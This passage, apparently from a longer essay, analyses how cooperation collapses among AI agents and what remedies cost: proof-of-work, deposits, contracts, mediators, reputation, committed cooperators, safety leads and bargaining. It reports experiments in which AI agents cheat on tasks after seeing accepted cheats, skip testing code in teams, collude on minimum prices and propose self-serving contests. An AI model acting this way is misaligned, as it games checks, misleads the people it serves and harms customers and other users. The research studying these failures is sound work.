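People's reluctance to retaliate gives them a good deal more time to respond when defection spreads. If each person has one meeting a day, and a cooperator who meets a defector has a 10% chance of starting to defect, a population of a million has almost five months to respond. With the same 10% chance, agents that meet once a second have less than two and a half minutes.

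A collapse can also stop partway if defectors go back to cooperating. Suppose half of all meetings with a defector convert a cooperator, and a fifth of defectors reform each round. Defection then levels off at 60% of the population. If at least half of defectors reform each round, it dies out. Defection can take hold only if each early defector converts more than one other participant, on average, before it reforms. This may be why isolated lapses usually don't spread, and why a group can recover from one bad week but not from another when people are only slightly less forgiving. Overloading enforcers can prevent recovery, because unpunished defectors have less reason to reform.

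Defection also spreads more slowly when people deal repeatedly with the same neighbours, who deal with one another, as most people do. The fast formula assumes random partners. If each participant on a grid deals only with its six nearest neighbours, a breakdown spreads outwards in a ring and reaches at most 1 + 3t(t + 1) participants in t rounds. It then takes about 12 rounds to reach half of 1,000 participants and about 408 to reach half of a million. Vaid found a smaller difference in the expected direction, with 26% of agents cheating in clustered networks and 34% in random ones. With only 256 agents, cheating doesn't have far to spread, and the experiment had little power to detect a difference. An online service that pairs strangers from all over the world loses the delay that clustering provides.

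Victims don't always have a reason to retaliate against the next stranger. In *Enforcing social norms*, Deb and González-Díaz (2019) describe buyers who choose between an expensive and a cheap product, and sellers who choose between high and low effort. Suppose there are 100 of each, and one seller has just cheated a buyer. The buyer's next seller is almost certainly honest, so the expensive product is worth 1.97 to the buyer on average and the cheap one only 0.99. Retaliating by buying the cheap product would halve the buyer's payoff, so the buyer doesn't retaliate and the breakdown doesn't start. This protects honest sellers from mistakes, but also shields the cheat from punishment. Deb and González-Díaz restore the threat by having buyers delay retaliation until they expect enough others to join in.

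How quickly participants can change their behavior also limits how fast defection spreads. A web crawler may request thousands of pages a minute, but its operator decides whether it obeys robots.txt. On TollBit's network, the share of AI requests that violated robots.txt grew about ninefold during 2025, doubling roughly every four months, partly because site owners added new restrictions. By contrast, an AI agent that reads its teammates' work can change its behavior during a single task.

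The change may last into the next task but carry over much less to a new agent. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted also cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the new problem's record was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Starting new sessions might therefore limit how much cheating carries over, unless the new agents can read the old record.

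## Ways to restore cooperation and what they cost

Restarting agents may stop a bad habit from spreading, but the agents still gain as much as before by defecting. A lasting remedy has to change what agents must give up to act, the agreements that bind them, or who is in the group. Each of these changes burdens someone, often someone who didn't cause the trouble.

### Charging for each act

A defector pays an entry fee once for each name it uses. A fee for every act adds up, so it should work better against an agent that acts thousands of times under one name.

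The best-known proposal of this kind was for email. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed that the sender's computer solve a small problem before sending each message. Like an Anubis puzzle, the problem has to be much harder to solve than to check. One example is finding a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a large prime. With a 1,024-bit prime, finding the number takes about a thousand multiplications or more, while checking it takes one. The problem also depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a sender can't reuse an old solution.

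If a computer must solve a ten-second puzzle for each email it sends, someone who writes 20 emails a day will hardly notice, but sending a million will take one computer 116 days. Recipients could exempt their friends, and senders of legitimate bulk mail could pay a fee to skip the computation.

In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how much computation each email would have to require to deter spammers. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run and that the spammer would want another $1 in profit. Spammers had charged 0.1 cents per email in the past, and at that price 2,000 emails a day would bring in the $2. Each email would therefore have to take at least 43 seconds of work to keep a computer below 2,000 a day. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, so it would spend 43 minutes a day on this work.

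But spammers mostly used computers they had hijacked. With a million of these, limiting spam to 1% of legitimate email means allowing each computer only 250 messages a day, so each message must take 346 seconds of computation. A legitimate user's computer would then spend almost six hours a day on the average 60 emails, and many people send more. In records from a large British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton found that 1.56% of senders exceeded 250 emails a day. Because people send email in bursts, 13% exceeded the equivalent hourly rate, which a hijacked computer could keep up all night. Some of these senders were mailing lists that the scheme would exempt, but the burden on the rest was too heavy. CircleID reports that Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers made the scheme unusable.

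Puzzles work even less well against AI agents that send job applications or bug reports. At four cents an hour for computing, a puzzle that takes 346 seconds costs about 0.4 cents to solve. That would make spam unprofitable for a sender who earns 0.1 cents per email, but it wouldn't deter someone hoping for a job. A puzzle that cost the sender $1 would take 25 hours, so charging money is more practical, as some websites have found with crawlers.

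### Deposits that good senders get back

A flat charge can deter careless senders, but careful senders pay the same amount. In the earlier open-source example, a sender gains 10 if the project accepts a submission, and an AI agent can prepare one for 0.05. The project benefits from reading a submission only if it has at least a 12.5% chance of acceptance. A charge of 1.20 would deter senders whose submissions fall below that threshold.

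A deposit that the sender loses only after a rejection can have the same effect. If the deposit is D and the chance of acceptance is q, sending is worthwhile when 10q − 0.05 is at least (1 − q)D. At q = 12.5%, the sender breaks even with a deposit of about 1.37.

| Chance of acceptance | Average loss with a charge | Average loss with a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 12.5% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
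| 50% | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1.20 | 0.14 |

Both methods still work when acting takes little effort, because the expected loss grows with every submission. With the deposit, someone who sends a thousand submissions, each with a 5% chance of success, would gain 450 on average but forfeit about 1,300 in deposits.

Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed such a deposit for email, called an attention bond. Recipients choose how much money a stranger must put at risk to send a first message. They argue that a tax on every message can block some messages that would benefit both sides and still let harmful ones through. Joseph and Thevaranjan (2008), in *Investigating pricing solutions to combat spam*, discuss a version for marketers, in which an intermediary holds the money and the sender forfeits it if the recipient marks the email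 as unwanted.

The main weakness is that somebody has to judge each message and may profit from judging it unfairly. If the project keeps forfeited deposits and a review takes effort worth 1, the project gains 0.37 each time it rejects a worthless submission. It could then profit by inviting submissions it doesn't want. The blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice objected that attention bonds would be "a non-stop source of fraud and scams". Giving forfeited deposits to charity would remove this temptation, but the deposits would then no longer compensate the project for its reviews.

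Deposits also penalise honest people who are unlucky. Knuth's readers who reported real errors without knowing that others had already found them would have lost their deposits. Beginners are more likely than experts to lose a deposit and may have less money to spare.

### Contracts and mediators

Instead of charging for an act in advance, participants can agree on what will happen if someone defects. Suppose two players of the prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 0.5 sign a contract under which anyone who defects on a cooperator pays that cooperator 0.6. Their payoffs become:

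| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 0.1 |
| Defect | 0.9 | 0 |

Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment larger than both g and l has this effect. The players don't need to meet again or trust each other, and if both cooperate, no money changes hands.

Fines require an enforcer who can see what agents did and collect the money. If the enforcer catches one defection in ten, the fine has to be at least 5 to deter a gain of 0.5. A defector who can vanish and return under a new name won't pay, so strangers have to pay a deposit beforehand.

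A mediator instead makes choices on the players' behalf. It announces that if both players delegate to it, it will cooperate for both, and if only one does, it will defect for that one. A player whose partner delegates gets 1 by delegating too and 0 by refusing and defecting. If the partner doesn't delegate, delegating gives the same payoff as defecting. This works without payments, but the players have to give up control and be sure the mediator will do what it announced.

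Mediation is harder in large groups. In the four-player public goods game from the first section, everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if none do. If the mediator contributes for its members only when all four delegate, one refusal ends cooperation for everybody. If it also contributes when only three delegate, the fourth gets 2.5 by refusing, compared with 2 by joining. Large open groups nearly always contain someone who won't join, so their mediator needs a way to exclude outsiders from the benefits.

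### Comparing the remedies with AI agents

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared agreements, repetition and reputation across more than 50,000 decisions by AI agents. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a game about sharing the returns on an investment, and a game where each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The researchers told six models (counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two) to maximise their own points.

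For contracts and mediation, each agent drafted a proposal and the agents voted on them. They then played under the winning proposal, though each agent could still decline it. With repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of playing together again after each round. With reputation, agents changed partners each round and saw a record of the new partner's last three rounds. In a second version of reputation, they also saw what that partner's earlier partners had done.

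The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after 1,000 steps in which models that earned more spread through the population. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't calculate that average for reputation.

| Remedy | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
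| Reputation, including earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a remedy, the five more recent models almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated often. But the recent models were better at using the agreements. Under mediation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.85 and 0.87, while GPT-4o scored 0.24, partly because it often failed to delegate even when it had identified delegating as the best choice. More capable agents may therefore need formal agreements more than older ones did, and also use them more effectively.

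When contracts were enforced, copying successful models increased cooperation, whereas in the simulations by Willis and colleagues it nearly destroyed cooperation in large groups. Under an enforced contract, defectors earn less than cooperators, so users who care only about earnings abandon defecting models.

All four remedies can support full cooperation in theory, so the differences in their results come from how the agents used them. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts are easy to understand because they state the new incentives outright, while agents have to interpret a reputation. Agents given the longer records did worse. They were also less willing to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record.

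Contracts benefited some agents more than others. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if every agent had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Some of the money therefore came from agents that agreed to poor terms or were too generous, and in real life their users would have lost that money.

The ranking is a fair guide for small groups with perfect enforcement, since no game had more than three players and no player could break a contract, deny what it had done or return under another name. A contract is probably still the best choice when software can observe every act, because enforcing it for one more act then takes almost no extra work. It helps much less when the parties can disagree about how good the work was.

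### Reputation among agents that choose their partners

Reputation was far more effective in another experiment. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let 20 agents write down what they thought of one another, pass it on as gossip and decide whom to deal with again. The agents, which ran on the small model GPT-4o mini, played a prisoner's dilemma, chose whether to join an energy-saving programme, or invested money with one another. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds.

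| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Agents with good reputations formed clusters and cut off those with bad ones. CoopEval's agents had to play whichever partner they drew, which may explain much of the difference. Gossip added little. In the energy-saving game, about 90% of it was praise, which is of limited use for warning others about cheats.

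Ren and colleagues also made some agents care about the common good from the beginning, which gave the groups a head start. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) criticises this choice and studies gossip among purely self-interested agents instead. Ren and colleagues' agents kept their names throughout, so none could escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name.

### Adding agents that always cooperate

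A few participants who always cooperate might rescue a group, if a few who always defect can ruin one. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put zero, one or two agents that always cooperate into groups of ten. The other agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. In each of ten rounds, every agent chose how much of its wealth to put into a common pool, and the total was tripled and shared equally.

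Without committed cooperators, contributions started at about 55% of the agents' wealth and fell by roughly three percentage points a round. Having one committed cooperator in ten agents almost stopped the decline, and with two in ten, contributions rose by about one point a round. Showing every agent's contribution, instead of only the average, helped about as much as adding one cooperator.

However, the other agents hadn't become more generous. They gave less, relative to what they expected from others, when two cooperators were present. When Hu and colleagues then moved the agents into a single round with nine strangers, those from the groups with cooperators generally gave no more than the rest. The effect seems to last only while somebody keeps supplying cooperators.

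Committed cooperators are expensive for their operators, because each gets back only 0.3 of every token it contributes, while the other nine members together receive 2.7. AI makes it cheap to create another cooperator but doesn't reduce the cost of its contributions. If defectors double a population of 10,000 by opening new accounts, keeping the share of committed cooperators at 10% takes another 1,000 cooperators, each contributing everything it has. The experiment can't show whether the share or the number of committed cooperators matters, because every group had ten members.

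### Making one agent responsible

Some groups fail because every member leaves a necessary job to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had teams of Claude agents write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average spending below $1,000 a patient, but doing both was impossible. A manager divided the work among eight coders.

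The teams' programs caught fewer cases than programs written by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview and about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but one point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. So how a model behaves alone or in one team is a poor predictor of how it will behave in another team.

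On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. Checking the whole program was a public good inside the team, and each coder kept to its own part.

Asking the coders to review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling all of them that they were responsible for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code, worked better. Across the five models, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 points, and a written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15. Together they added 32 points, more than the 24-point gap between an ordinary team and a single agent. The lead alone gave uneven results with two of the models, and even with both measures, Opus 4.6 remained eight points below a single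 agent on the news task.

The hospital would pay for the improvement, because catching more cases meant treating more patients at $4,000 each. The remedy otherwise costs little, but one lead can check only so much work, so a team of thousands would need several. It also depends on a single operator who can give the lead authority over everyone else, and strangers who share an online service have no such operator.

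### Letting agents write the rules

Strangers could instead vote on their own rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a fishery, and each needed seven units of fish a round to survive. They could propose laws, such as a catch limit or a tax, written as short programs. Software tested each proposal, and those that won a majority vote applied from then on.

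When fish were plentiful, no one starved during the 12 rounds in 75% of runs with laws and 52.5% of runs without them. This difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. When the lake could no longer feed all five group members, no one starved in 2.5% of runs with laws, and someone starved in every run without them.

The agents often proposed expelling members to reduce the catch, but they passed only 1.6% of the bills for which the preview named a victim. When Rehm had agents vote repeatedly on one such law, 8% approved it if the preview named the agent to be removed, and 55% approved it if the removal would come later and the ballot didn't name the agent.

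Starting with 100 units in a common treasury raised survival under scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%. In ten of the eleven successful runs, the agents used the money to keep all five members alive. Extra reasoning raised survival by the same amount, but always by removing members. Voting can't remove a shortage, only decide who bears it, and members agree more easily when the group can compensate those who lose out. Votes are also easy to capture where creating accounts takes little money or effort.

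### The case for cheap bargaining

The most hopeful view is that agents will settle most disputes without a vote or a common set of rules. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if people know who has the right to what, and bargaining costs nothing, they will agree on any change that leaves all of them better off.

Suppose one assistant holds tonight's last place on the shared service for a job worth 3 to its user, and another user would value the place at 10. Any price between 3 and 10 benefits both. If negotiating took each person effort worth 4, the total of 8 would exceed their combined gain of 7, and they wouldn't bother. If agents can negotiate for 0.05 each, nearly all of the gain remains. Savings like this are why Krier hopes for bargaining on a large scale and Shahidi and colleagues expect cheaper contracts. The argument is strong because it relies on the same fall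 in effort that weakens norms, and because it doesn't require anyone to be generous.

Anthropic's translation test offers some support, since 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. A run counted as a truce only if all three agents agreed. In several runs, the agents held a contest to see whose translation of the program performed best, and the losers gave way.

To end the conflict, the losing agents gave up what their users had asked for. The terms were not always neutral. One agent proposed a contest that it expected its own language to win, and described the idea in its reasoning as "self-serving but genuinely principled". The truces that followed a win by force presumably favoured the winner. The result shows that capable agents can end a conflict, but not that they will divide the gains fairly.

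### Where bargaining breaks down

Three agents negotiating in pairs form three pairs, but ten thousand form about 50 million. Each offer takes little effort to send, and another agent has to read it. A central market avoids this because each agent can send one bid instead of thousands of offers. Someone has to run the market, and it may need to require a small deposit on each bid to discourage bids that the bidder doesn't intend to honour.

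Free negotiation also doesn't make agents honest about what they want. Suppose instead that the holder's job is equally likely to be worth 6 or nothing, and only the holder knows which. The other assistant, whose job is still worth 10, can offer 6 and gain 4 for certain. If it offers almost nothing, the holder accepts half the time, and the other assistant gains about 5 on average. So it makes the low offer, and half the time they miss a deal that would have benefited both. A second, higher offer wouldn't solve the problem, because a holder that expected one would refuse the first.

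Agents with weaker models may be the most easily misled by an informant's lies. Anthropic tested how well an agent chose routes when it relied on four informants, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

Paying people to stop doing harm can attract more people who do it. If users of the shared service offered each greedy assistant 0.5 to hold back, someone could open a thousand accounts and collect 500. Bargaining therefore works only after someone has decided how much each user is entitled to, which requires a way to tell users apart. Bargaining can also harm outsiders. Anthropic's sellers bargained easily and successfully when they agreed on minimum prices, but their customers would have paid more as a result. Tewolde therefore warns against assuming that more cooperation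 is safer in itself.

Finally, somebody has to make the parties keep their word. Talking didn't stop Anthropic's agents from defecting together in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and nobody will go to court over a deal worth a few cents. Small bargains need an enforcer that already controls the resource at stake. The company that runs the shared service could give each verified user a quota, let agents trade quotas, and refuse any request that exceeded them.
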